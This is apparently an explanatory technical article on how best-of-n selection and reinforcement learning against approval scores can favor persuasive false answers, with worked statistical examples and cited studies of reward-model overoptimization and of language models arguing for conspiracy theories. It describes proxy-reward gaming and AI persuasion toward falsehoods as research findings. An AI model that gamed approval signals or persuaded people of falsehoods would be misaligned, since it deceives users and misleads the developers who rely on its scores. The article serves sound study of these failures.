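# Selecting the most-approved answer when true answers have only a small average advantage

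## What does it mean to select the answer people approve of most?

Language models can answer the same question differently each time because they choose each word partly at random. Developers use this variety to improve their models by collecting people's judgments of many answers and steering the models toward the kind that people rate most highly. But people sometimes approve of a false answer because it is fluent, sounds confident or supports what they already believe.

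Suppose, though, that people lean slightly toward the truth, so that true answers get somewhat higher ratings than false ones on average. The highest-rated answer will still not necessarily be true most of the time, because it comes from the few answers with extreme ratings, and those may be mostly false even when the average over all answers favors true ones.

### How approval becomes a number

The *base model* is the model that produces the candidate answers, before any selection or further training. Its *true share* on a given question, p, is the probability that a single answer from it is true. An answer's *approval score* is the number that a human judge, or a model imitating one, gives it.

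People are too slow and too expensive to score every answer, so developers train a *reward model* to predict their approval. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Annotators compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit the reward model to these choices using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that people prefer one over the other. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if one answer leads by a point, its chance is about 73%. The reward model learns which answers people pick, so an answer's truth affects its score only as far as truth influenced those picks.

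### Two ways to optimize approval

The simpler method is *best-of-n*. The system draws n answers from the base model, scores each one with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. The base model does not change.

The AI company Anthropic reported a result of this kind in 2025 for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software-repair tasks. The system made several attempts at each task in parallel and discarded those that broke existing tests. An internal scoring model then picked the best remaining attempt. The success rate was 82.0%, against 77.2% for single attempts, though part of the gain may come from discarding the attempts that broke tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* gives similar figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4: 79.4% with selection and 72.5% without. According to Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*,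 users could not access the version that produced the higher Claude 4 scores. Anthropic did not explain in either announcement how it trained the scoring model, which may have learned more from test results than from human approval.

Best-of-n can also be used for training. Developers generate several answers to each question, keep the best-scoring one, and train the model further on the answers they kept. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the usual number of answers at 4 to 64 and reports that many production models are trained this way. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) tested a related technique on Google's Gemma models. It trains a model to imitate the output of best-of-n, so that users get a similar result without the model having to generate many answers each time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests checking the training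 by training a second copy on answers picked at random. If the copy trained on high-scoring answers does no better, the scores or the candidate answers carry no useful signal for that task.

The other method is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. Without a brake, this can carry the model a long way from where it started, toward whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore add a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving the trained model's answer probabilities away from those of the base model. Training looks for the model π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

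$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

The training objective is the average approval score r of the trained model's answers y to a question x, minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the base model, averaged over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the trained model concentrates on answers that the base model rarely gives. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the base model, even when moving further away would raise the approval score.

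OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) followed this recipe, as described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) presents it as a standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant, and gives ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as examples. Both methods let us adjust how strongly they favor answers with higher approval. This *selection strength* is n in best-of-n and 1/β in reinforcement learning.

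### What it can mean that truth has an edge

"True answers get more approval" can describe at least three different facts about the scores.

True answers can have an advantage over false ones in three senses. First, they can have a positive *average edge*, written δ, which is the mean approval score of true answers minus that of false ones. Second, they can have a *pairwise win rate* above one half, where the rate is the probability that a random true answer scores above a random false one. Third, they can be especially common in the *upper tail*, the rare, highest-scoring part of the distribution. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) note in *Best-of-Tails* that as n grows, the extreme tail increasingly determines what best-of-n returns.

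In an invented example, a base model has ten equally likely answers to a question, five true and five false, and a judge scores them from 0 to 10. The true answers are all competent and similar. Two of the false answers are very persuasive and three are clumsy, so the true answers can score higher on average even though the highest-scoring answer is false.

| Rank | Approval score | True or false |
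|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | False |
| 2 | 7.0 | False |
| 3 | 6.4 | True |
| 4 | 6.2 | True |
| 5 | 6.0 | True |
| 6 | 5.8 | True |
| 7 | 5.6 | True |
| 8 | 5.0 | False |
| 9 | 4.0 | False |
| 10 | 3.0 | False |

The true answers average 6.0 and the false ones 5.4, a difference of 0.6. The true answer scores higher in 15 of the 25 possible pairs of one true and one false answer, a pairwise win rate of 60%. But the two highest-scoring answers are both false.

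Best-of-n lowers accuracy here once n exceeds two. The system draws n times from the ten answers, with repeats allowed, and returns the most-approved answer it drew. That answer is true when the system draws at least one true answer and neither of the two persuasive falsehoods, which happens with probability 0.8ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ. This probability is 50% with one draw, 55% with two, 48.5% with three, about 32% with five, about 11% with ten and roughly 1 in 87 with twenty.

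The small gain at n = 2 follows from the pairwise win rate. When the system draws two answers, selection matters only if one is true and the other false, and the pairwise win rate is the chance that the true one then wins. A win rate above one half therefore guarantees that choosing between two answers is better than taking one at random, but it doesn't guarantee the same for choosing among ten.

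The average edge tells us even less, because best-of-n takes no notice of how far apart the scores are. Suppose the judge had given the false answers 10, 9, 5.5, 5 and 4.5. Their mean would be 6.8 and the average edge would turn negative, but every true answer would still beat the same three false ones and lose to the same two. The pairwise win rate and the result of best-of-n would stay exactly as they were. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved the general version: for a given question, the accuracy of best-of-n depends only on the true share and on how well the scores, used as a cutoff at each possible level, separate true answers from false ones. (Reinforcement learning differs here, since the size of a score matters to it as well as the rank.)

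All of these calculations assume a fixed pool, meaning that the base model produces the same answers with the same probabilities and scores. A larger n changes only which of those answers the system returns. This assumption holds until reinforcement learning is introduced, because training changes the probabilities.

### Where the worry comes from

An early sign of the problem came from school mathematics. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had a language model write many solutions to each problem and trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. The system returned the solution the verifier ranked highest. This helped about as much as making the language model thirty times larger. But when the researchers varied the number of solutions for a model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy rose until about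 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly, which a wide enough search eventually finds.

The verifier was trained on whether final answers were correct, not on human approval, so the decline can occur without a human weakness for persuasive falsehoods. Any learned scorer that overrates some wrong answers can cause it, given enough candidates.

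Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, then measured the effect systematically. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. When they optimized against the proxies, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

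For best-of-n, the gain in gold score fitted the curve d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the selected answers are no better than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on chance.

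Gao and colleagues worked out what would happen if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Part of each gain in the proxy score would come from noise, but the expected gold score would still rise with every increase in the proxy score. Some other kind of error is needed to explain why the gold score falls instead of leveling off. Gao and colleagues mainly suspected that hard optimization leads to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, where the patterns it learned no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The assumption of independent noise also fails if errors vary more among false answers than among true ones.

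This experiment can tell us only so much about truth, because the gold model was itself a reward model trained on human preferences. The score that rose and fell measured the approval of a better judge. Gao and colleagues state that their set-up leaves out another source of error, the gap between what labellers choose and what they actually want, including cases where an answer only appears to be what they asked for. If people systematically prefer certain falsehoods, the gold model will score those falsehoods higher too, and the gold score can keep rising while the share of true answers falls.

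Later work found a similar pattern in other settings. Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) documents over-optimization in these methods too, and the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fits the results closely. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied computer programs that a system keeps rewriting until they pass a set of tests. Some wrong programs pass, and more attempts do not make the tests stricter, so accuracy has a ceiling no matter how many attempts the system makes. When they counted the harm done by these wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

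A decline is also hard to predict. Dorner and colleagues showed that results at small n generally cannot predict results at large n, because the two depend on different parts of the score distribution. Two scorers can perform equally well with a few candidates but very differently with many.

Collecting more comparisons increases the achievable gain, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a judge of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. By that rule, a developer has to square the number of comparisons to double the KL divergence up to which optimization keeps helping.

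*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) comes closer to the question of truth because it uses answers whose correctness can be checked. It reports best-of-32 selection by 14 reward models (one of which only measures length) on five sets of questions, making 70 combinations. In 30 of them, the reward model did worse than a rule that ignores content and always returns the answer in the same position, such as the seventh. The researchers helped the rule by picking the best position in hindsight, but it is still a very weak baseline.

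In the same data, pairwise accuracy was still a fair guide to which reward model to choose at n = 32, even though many of the models were hardly worth using. Ranking the models by pairwise accuracy came close to ranking them by how well they selected answers, with a median rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Ranking them by the ordinary correlation between scores and correctness gave a median of 0.64.

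## How can true answers win on average and still lose the top place?

A simple model with two groups of answers, true and false, can reproduce the rise and later fall in accuracy that Cobbe and colleagues saw in school mathematics. In this model, each answer from the base model is true with probability p, independently of the others, so among n answers about np are true and n(1−p) are false. The approval scores of true answers follow one distribution and those of false answers another. Best-of-n returns a true answer exactly when the highest-scoring true answer outscores the highest-scoring false one.

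Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) based their analysis in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* on this contest between two maxima. The number of true answers varies from batch to batch. With n = 100 and p = 1/2, it usually lies between 40 and 60. Yano and colleagues proved that this variation hardly matters at large n, as long as a few more or fewer true answers would not change the outcome much. The two group sizes can then be treated as fixed, leaving only the question of how the best score in each group rises as the group grows.

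### Going from one answer to two

With a single answer, the true share is p. With two answers, both are true with probability p². One is true and one is false with probability 2p(1−p), and the true one then wins with probability W, the pairwise win rate. If Sₙ stands for the true share after best-of-n, the change is

$$S_2-S_1 \;=\; p^2+2p(1-p)W-p \;=\; p(1-p)(2W-1)$$

The change is positive whenever W is above one half, as before, but its size also depends on p. The factor p(1−p) is largest, at 1/4, when p = 1/2. It shrinks when the base model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because it then rarely gives one true answer and one false one.

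In the earlier example with ten invented answers, half of them true, choosing between two raised the chance of picking a true answer by five percentage points. If only one answer in twenty were true, the same 60% win rate would raise it by less than one point.

### What a larger n depends on

Two answers drawn at random usually have ordinary levels of approval, so W depends mostly on the bulk of the two distributions, but the winner among a hundred answers has unusually high approval.

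Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use an exact formula for this shift. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, where u = 0.9 means that it outscores 90% of the answers the base model would produce. Let Q(u) be the fraction of answers at that rank that are true. Then

$$S_n=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{\,n-1}\,du$$

An answer at rank u wins only if the other n−1 answers all rank below it, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. The winner is equally likely to come from any rank when n = 1, but comes from the top 1% of answers about half the time when n = 64.

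The formula also limits how much the top-scored answers can affect accuracy at a given n. Suppose two scorers agree about everything except the top 1 in 10,000 answers. Gui and colleagues proved that the scorers' accuracies under best-of-n can differ by at most n times that fraction, which for best-of-10 is a tenth of a percentage point. At n = 100,000, the winner almost always comes from that top fraction. Dorner and colleagues showed that results at small n generally cannot predict results at large n, and rare answers like these are one reason.

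Gui and colleagues also proved that the curve of accuracy against n can change direction fewer times than Q does, but not more. If answers become more likely to be true as their rank rises to some point, and less likely beyond it, accuracy has at most one peak.

### How fast the best score rises

We model the two score distributions as normal distributions, or bell curves, because these are the easiest to work with. A normal distribution's mean μ is the center of the scores, and its standard deviation σ, or spread, measures how far the scores typically lie from the mean.

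Among m normal scores, the best one should lie near the level that about one score in m exceeds. The fraction of scores more than x standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). The expected number of scores above that level is therefore about m·e^(−x²/2), and setting this equal to one gives x = √(2 ln m). The best of m scores is then approximately

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$$

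This grows very slowly. The best of a thousand scores typically lies about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a million about 4.8, and the best of a billion about 6. (The approximation overstates all of these somewhat, which matters below.)

A higher mean raises a group's best score by the same amount whatever the group's size, but a larger spread raises it by more as the group grows. If true answers have the higher mean and false answers the larger spread, the true answers' advantage stays fixed while the false answers' advantage increases with n.

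The same thing happens when employers or universities pick the top candidates from noisy estimates. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies two groups of candidates with the same distribution of true quality. The estimates are right on average for both groups but noisier for one. The noisier group gets more than its share of places if the selector takes fewer than half of all candidates, but less than its share if the selector takes more than half, because its bad estimates are also more extreme.

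In the hiring model, requiring equal selection rates across groups raises the average quality of those selected. The same remedy does not work for answers because it requires sorting them into true and false first, and a system that could do that would not need approval scores.

### Four patterns of accuracy

Yano and colleagues distinguish four patterns by how the accuracy curve starts and ends. The pairwise win rate determines whether accuracy rises or falls from n = 1 to n = 2, and the upper tails determine whether it approaches 100% or 0% as n grows without limit.

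| Pairwise win rate | Group that dominates the upper tail | Typical accuracy as n grows | Condition for normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above one half | True | Steady improvement | True answers have the higher mean and at least as large a spread |
| Below one half | True | Fall, then recovery | False answers have the higher mean, true answers the larger spread |
| Above one half | False | Rise, then decline | True answers have the higher mean, false answers the larger spread |
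| Below one half | False | Steady decline | False answers have the higher mean and at least as large a spread |

In a borderline case, neither tail dominates and accuracy settles between the two extremes. If scores are normally distributed, this happens only when the two groups have exactly the same mean and spread, which Yano and colleagues expect to be very rare.

The normal conditions are simple because each half of the question has a simple answer. The pairwise win rate for normal scores is

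$$W=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_F^2}}\right)$$

where δ is the average edge, σT and σF are the spreads of the true and false scores, and Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The win rate is above one half exactly when δ is positive. The upper tail belongs to the group with the larger spread, however small the difference, and the means matter only if the spreads are equal. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives the same rule for the highest reward when rewards come from a mixture of two normal distributions.

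Gui and colleagues call this "scale beats shift", and the reason lies in the formula for the bell curve. Place the false mean at zero and the true mean at δ. The ratio of true to false answers at a score s is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\sigma_F}{\sigma_T}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s^2}{2\sigma_F^2}-\frac{(s-\delta)^2}{2\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

In the exponent, the spreads multiply s² while δ multiplies only s, so the squared terms outweigh everything else at high enough scores. If σF is larger than σT, the exponent is a downward-opening parabola. The fraction of true answers therefore rises with the score up to one point, then falls toward zero. By the result on turning points, accuracy under best-of-n then rises to a single peak and declines as n grows.

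Gui and colleagues tested a version of this in simulations where quality varied continuously instead of being true or false. Each answer's score was its quality plus normal noise, and the size of the noise depended on the quality. When the worst answers had the noisiest scores, the quality of the selected answer fell at large n in four of six settings, in one case to below the level of a random choice. In one of those four settings, the scores still had a ranking accuracy of 0.83. When the best answers had the noisiest scores, the quality of the selected answer was highest at n = 512, the largest number tested, in all six settings.

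### A worked example

Suppose half of the base model's answers are true, and true answers score 0.3 higher on average than false ones. The standard deviation of the scores is 1 for true answers and 1.2, 1.1 or 1.05 for false answers. The table also includes the case of equal standard deviations for comparison.

| Spread of false scores | Pairwise win rate | True share at n = 2 | True share at n = 100 |
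|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 58.4% | 54.2% | about 68% |
| 1.05 | 58.2% | 54.1% | about 61% |
| 1.10 | 58.0% | 54.0% | about 55% |
| 1.20 | 57.6% | 53.8% | about 42% |

The win rate is about 58% in every row, and best-of-2 accuracy is also almost the same across rows. A developer would need tens of thousands of comparisons to tell the rows apart by their win rates. But at n = 100, the share of selected answers that are true ranges from about 68% down to 42%, and the low end is worse than taking a single answer at random.

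With a false spread of 1.2, accuracy peaks at about 54.5% with three or four answers, then falls back to about 50% by 20 answers and roughly 30% by 1,000.

There is also a ceiling on what selection can achieve in these examples. Best-of-n returns a weighted average of the true shares at different scores, so it can never do better than the score at which answers are most often true. From the ratio above, the odds of truth at that score are the original odds multiplied by

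$$\frac{\sigma_F}{\sigma_T}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{2(\sigma_F^2-\sigma_T^2)}\right)$$

When the base model is right half the time, this limits accuracy to about 57% for a false spread of 1.2, 58% for 1.1 and 62% for 1.05, whatever the value of n. When true answers have only a small average edge and false ones a slightly larger spread, selection can raise accuracy by at most a few points, while at large n accuracy can fall nearly to zero.

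Even with equal spreads, the true share rises slowly. It eventually approaches 100%, but is still only about 81% after a million answers. A perfect checker would return a true answer whenever the batch contained one, so with p = 1/2 it would fail on average in only one of 1,024 batches of ten. More generally, Yano and colleagues found that with normal scores and a larger spread among true answers, the failure rate falls roughly as a power of n, while with a perfect checker it falls exponentially.

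### When does the best false answer catch up?

Yano and colleagues estimate the crossover by setting the two approximate maxima equal:

$$\delta+\sigma_T\sqrt{2\ln n}\;=\;\sigma_F\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

Solving for n gives

$$n^*=\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{2(\sigma_F-\sigma_T)^2}\right)$$

In the worked example, n* is about 3 for a false spread of 1.2, about 90 for 1.1 and about 66 million for 1.05. The estimate is so sensitive because it grows exponentially with the inverse square of the gap between the spreads. Each halving of the gap multiplies the exponent by four, from 1.125 to 4.5 and then to 18.

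This would make n* hard to use even if the model were exactly right. To tell a spread of 1.05 from one of 1.1 with reasonable confidence, a developer needs scores for around a thousand answers known to be false. Confusing the two changes the predicted crossover from 90 answers to 66 million.

The formula is also only a leading-order estimate, which means it keeps just the term that matters most when n is enormous. It treats each group as having n answers, although the two groups together have n and may be very unequal in size. It also places the best of m scores √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean. For ten scores this gives 2.1, but the level that one score in ten exceeds is only 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. For a thousand scores, the two figures are 3.7 and 3.1.

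A more accurate version defines the typical maximum of m scores as the level that one score in m exceeds. For both groups, this lies the same number of standard deviations above the mean if they are equally large. The typical maxima then tie when that number equals δ/(σF−σT), which happens when each group has about

$$\frac{1}{1-\Phi\!\left(\delta/(\sigma_F-\sigma_T)\right)}$$

members. In the example, the tie comes at 1.5, 3 and 6 standard deviations, and the groups need about 15, 740 and one billion members. Since half of the answers are true, the total number of answers is twice that.

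At the tie, true and false answers have roughly even chances of holding the top place. The base model in this example also started at about even, so by then the gain from selection is gone, and the best n must be smaller. With a false spread of 1.2 and 30 answers, a true answer holds the top place about 48% of the time.

Gui and colleagues' rule of thumb is that accuracy peaks at about n = u/(1−u), where u is the rank at which answers are most often true. With a false spread of 1.1, answers are most often true at a score of about 1.7. That score is higher than roughly 93% of all answers, so the rule puts the peak near n = 14.

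| Spread of false scores | n* from the formula | Total answers at which typical maxima tie | Approximate best n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| 1.10 | 90 | 1,480 | 14 |
| 1.05 | 66 million | 2 billion | 720 |

Yano and colleagues say that n* marks the crossover, not the best n, though the two agreed well in their simulations with normal scores. In these three cases, the two agree only for the largest spread. With a false spread of 1.05, the formula puts the crossover at tens of millions of answers, but accuracy peaks before a thousand. After that peak, accuracy declines very gradually.

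### Why false answers might vary more

The decline depends on false answers having a larger spread in approval than true ones, or at least a longer upper tail. One argument for this is that true answers all have to agree with the same facts, so they tend to resemble one another. False answers can depart from the facts in any direction, which makes some absurd and others neater or more welcome than the truth. When the truth is complicated, a false answer can also be simpler, and judges may prefer it because they feel surer that they understand it.

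Acerbi (2019), in *Cognitive attraction and online misinformation*, makes a similar argument about fake news. Misinformation has the advantage of "not being constrained by reality", so people can make it more appealing and memorable than real news. This need not be deliberate, because websites that publish dull hoaxes may lose their readers and disappear. Best-of-n can work the same way. Selection will find whichever false answers the judge happens to rate highly, even if the base model does not generate them to mislead anyone.

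Acerbi examined 260 articles from 26 websites known for hoaxes and found that 86% contained at least one of seven attention-grabbing features, such as threats, gossip or celebrities. The study had no comparison group of accurate articles, so it doesn't show whether false stories have more of these features than true ones. Only around 5% of the articles involved the supernatural. Acerbi suggests that misinformation may have to stay believable, which would limit how far it can depart from the facts.

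A commenter on the forum post *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* goes further, saying that the strongest evidence on social media is often false because false claims can be better optimized to spread. This is more relevant to the model because it concerns the most persuasive claims rather than the average ones, but the commenter gives no data.

### Why they might not

A judge who finds the mistake in a false answer can mark it down, however well written it is. True answers can also draw on real evidence, which should hold together when someone checks it. If the most persuasive answers persuade through strong evidence, the answers with the highest approval may be mostly true.

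Some experiments on persuasion support this. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI system that argued against the theories. When the researchers told the system to present relevant facts without trying to persuade, belief still fell by about 12 points, about as much as with the ordinary instructions. When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments, the result differed sharply from those in all the other conditions. The researchers concluded that evidence was a key driver of the effect. But the experiments only tested persuasion against conspiracy theories, and a false answer can come with invented evidence.

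Evidence that people catch falsehoods is weaker. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), advisers argued for assigned answers to questions about science, logic and probability. Although the advisers found some wrong answers hard to defend coherently, arguing for the truth gave an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. True advice had no advantage when it was a one-line hint instead of a conversation.

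Catching errors can also widen the spread of false answers' scores without helping false answers win. Suppose judges notice the mistake in half of the false answers and give those answers very low scores. The false scores now vary more, but all the extra variation is at the bottom. A larger spread always brings a longer upper tail when scores are normally distributed, but not necessarily when they are lopsided. For best-of-n, judges need to catch the most persuasive falsehoods, because those compete for the top place.

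Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities against each other in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model then argued for or against it. In fact-checking, 91% of the theories were rated false. In the first study, with 1,092 participants, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these changes was not statistically significant, so the average advantage was close to zero.

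Very large changes in belief were more common among participants who heard the true side. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of those who heard arguments against the theory, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. This is evidence against falsehood having a longer upper tail, but part of the gap may come from the scale. Participants started at 55 on average, so a typical participant could move down by 55 points but up by only 45.

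Another study by Costello and colleagues points the other way. When they told the model to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favor of the theories dropped to 4.6 points, from 11.9 in an earlier study without that instruction. Its effect against them hardly changed, at 11.0 points compared with 12.9. Being free to say false things therefore greatly helped the side arguing for falsehoods, as the argument about not being bound by the facts predicts.

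None of these experiments measures the spread in the model. Belief changes differ partly because people differ, and each participant in the study by Costello and colleagues discussed a theory they chose themselves. A direct test needs many answers to the same question, with an approval score for each and a reliable check of which ones are true. Such data exist for reward models, and Yano and colleagues found a larger spread among false answers for most of the reward models they tested. Whether the same holds for human judges is still unknown.

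## How much does it matter that false answers are more numerous?

In the examples so far, half of the base model's answers were true, and accuracy fell because the false scores had a larger spread. On hard questions, false answers can also far outnumber true ones, which gives them more chances to get the top score. To isolate the effect of numbers, suppose that true and false scores have the same distribution, except that the true scores are shifted up by the average edge δ. The examples below keep δ = 0.3 but lower the share of true answers to 10%.

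### A curve that leaves numbers out

An ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows how well a scorer separates true answers from false ones, regardless of how many there are of each. Each point on the curve corresponds to a cutoff score. The horizontal axis shows the fraction of false answers that score above the cutoff, and the vertical axis shows the fraction of true answers that do. As the cutoff is lowered, the curve goes from the origin, where no answers are above the cutoff, to the top-right corner, where all of them are.

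In the earlier example with five true and five false answers, the two highest scores belonged to false answers. The curve therefore runs along the bottom until the cutoff has passed those two, which are 40% of the false answers. It then rises straight to the top as the cutoff passes the five true answers, and stays there. The area under the curve is 60%, the same as the pairwise win rate. These two quantities are equal for every scorer.

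Dorner and colleagues express the accuracy of best-of-n through this curve:

$$S_n \;=\; 1-(1-p)\,n\int_0^1\Big[(1-p)(1-F)+p\,\big(1-T(F)\big)\Big]^{n-1}dF$$

F is the fraction of false answers above a cutoff, and T(F) is the fraction of true answers above the same cutoff. The term after the minus sign is the chance that a false answer wins, and the expression in square brackets is the chance that a given one of the other answers scores below it. For the ten-answer example, the formula gives 0.8ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ, as before.

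The formula also shows that a majority of false answers, however large, cannot by itself make best-of-n worse than picking a single answer at random. If the true scores are the false scores shifted upward, true answers clear every cutoff at least as often as false ones, so T(F) is never below F. The bracket is then at most 1−F, the integral is at most 1/n, and Sₙ is at least p, the accuracy of a single random answer, though it may not be much higher.

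### Where accuracy ends up

As n grows, the winning score rises, and only the part of the curve nearest the origin still matters. Let s be the slope of the curve at the origin. It is the ratio of true to false answers among the highest scores, after correcting for how many there are of each. If the curve is smooth near the origin and starts there, Dorner and colleagues proved that accuracy tends to

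$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+1-p}$$

Equivalently, the odds of a true answer end up s times as high as in the base model. With p = 0.1, they start at 1 to 9, so best-of-n can approach even odds only if s is at least 9. With p = 0.01, s would have to be at least 99.

The exception is a scorer that ranks some fraction of the true answers above every false one. The curve then starts above the origin, and accuracy approaches 100% as the batch grows, because the batch will almost certainly contain one of those answers. Dorner and colleagues found the same limits for rejection sampling, which draws answers one at a time until one scores above a set threshold.

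### Three shapes of the upper tail

With a fixed shift, s depends on how quickly the upper tail thins out.

When scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the corrected ratio of true to false answers at score x is e^(0.3x − 0.045). This grows without limit, so s is infinite and accuracy eventually approaches 100%. But the ratio reaches 9 only at a score of about 7.5, more than seven standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-n needs roughly 8 trillion answers before it returns a true answer half the time.

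**Exponential scores.** Suppose the fraction of false answers scoring above x is e^(−x), an exponential distribution with scale 1. Shifting this distribution up by 0.3 for true answers multiplies the fraction above any high cutoff by e^0.3, or 1.35. The slope s is therefore 1.35, and accuracy levels off at 0.135/(0.135 + 0.9), about 13%. With n answers, the exact accuracy is 13.04% × (1 − 0.233ⁿ), which is already 13.0% with four answers.

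**Power-law scores.** A *heavy tail* shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so extreme scores are comparatively common. Suppose the fraction of false answers scoring above x is (1 + x/2)^(−3), which has the same mean as the exponential example. Far out in this tail, a shift of 0.3 hardly changes how many answers score above a cutoff, so the slope s is 1 and accuracy returns to the 10% it started from.

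| Number of answers | Normal scores | Exponential scores | Power-law scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 12.3% | 12.7% |
| 4 | 12.9% | 13.0% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 14.7% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 18.7% | 13.0% | 11.1% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 13.0% | 10.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

With four answers, accuracy is about 13% in every column. With two, it is highest for the power-law scores and lowest for the normal scores, and by ten answers that order has reversed.

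The columns diverge because the benefit of having nine times as many false answers depends on how scores are distributed. With exponential scores, the best of nine times as many answers is typically ln 9, or about 2.2 points, higher at any large n, so true answers' average advantage of 0.3 never makes up for it. With normal scores, the benefit shrinks as n grows, because the highest scores lie closer together. It is roughly 2.2/x points when the best scores are near x, so it falls to 0.3 when they are near 7.3. With power-law scores, having nine times as many answers roughly doubles the best score, so the benefit grows with n.

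Even with normal scores, selection does little to offset the larger number of false answers at practical values of n. With equal numbers of true and false answers, the same scores gave an accuracy of about 68% at n = 100, compared with 19% here. The odds of selecting a true answer differ between the two cases by a factor of about nine, which is almost exactly the ratio of false to true answers in the base model.

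Even when most answers are false, a large enough batch will usually contain a true one. With p = 0.1, a batch of ten contains at least one true answer 65% of the time, and a batch of 100 almost always does. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this probability coverage. High coverage leads to high accuracy only if something can verify the right answer, as a proof checker can, and most subjects have no such verifier.

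### Rating scales with a top mark

Scores from human judges often have no long upper tail, because rating scales stop at a maximum that many answers can share. If 30% of true answers and 25% of false ones get the top mark, the ratio s is 30/25, or 1.2, and with p = 0.1 accuracy levels off at 0.03/(0.03 + 0.225), about 12%. A batch of ten has a 95% chance of containing at least one top-marked answer, so at that size the system is mostly choosing at random among answers with the same top mark.

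*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this for any scale with a fixed set of marks. If the system breaks ties at random, accuracy approaches the share of true answers among those that receive the highest mark the judge ever gives. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) reaches an equivalent result for checkers that only accept or reject. The gain from selection depends on how much more often the checker accepts true answers than false ones, and it then levels off. In the example, the difference is only five percentage points, and selection closes about 2% of the gap between 10% and 100% accuracy.

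Iyengar also analyzed published verdicts from eight language models that judged answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.84. If only one answer in ten were correct, choosing at random among the accepted ones would raise accuracy to about 17%.

Asking more judges to break the ties hardly helped on MATH-500, because a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority verdict of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance rate of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The ratio of correct to wrong acceptance rates fell slightly, and the accuracy of the selected answers changed by at most 0.3 points.

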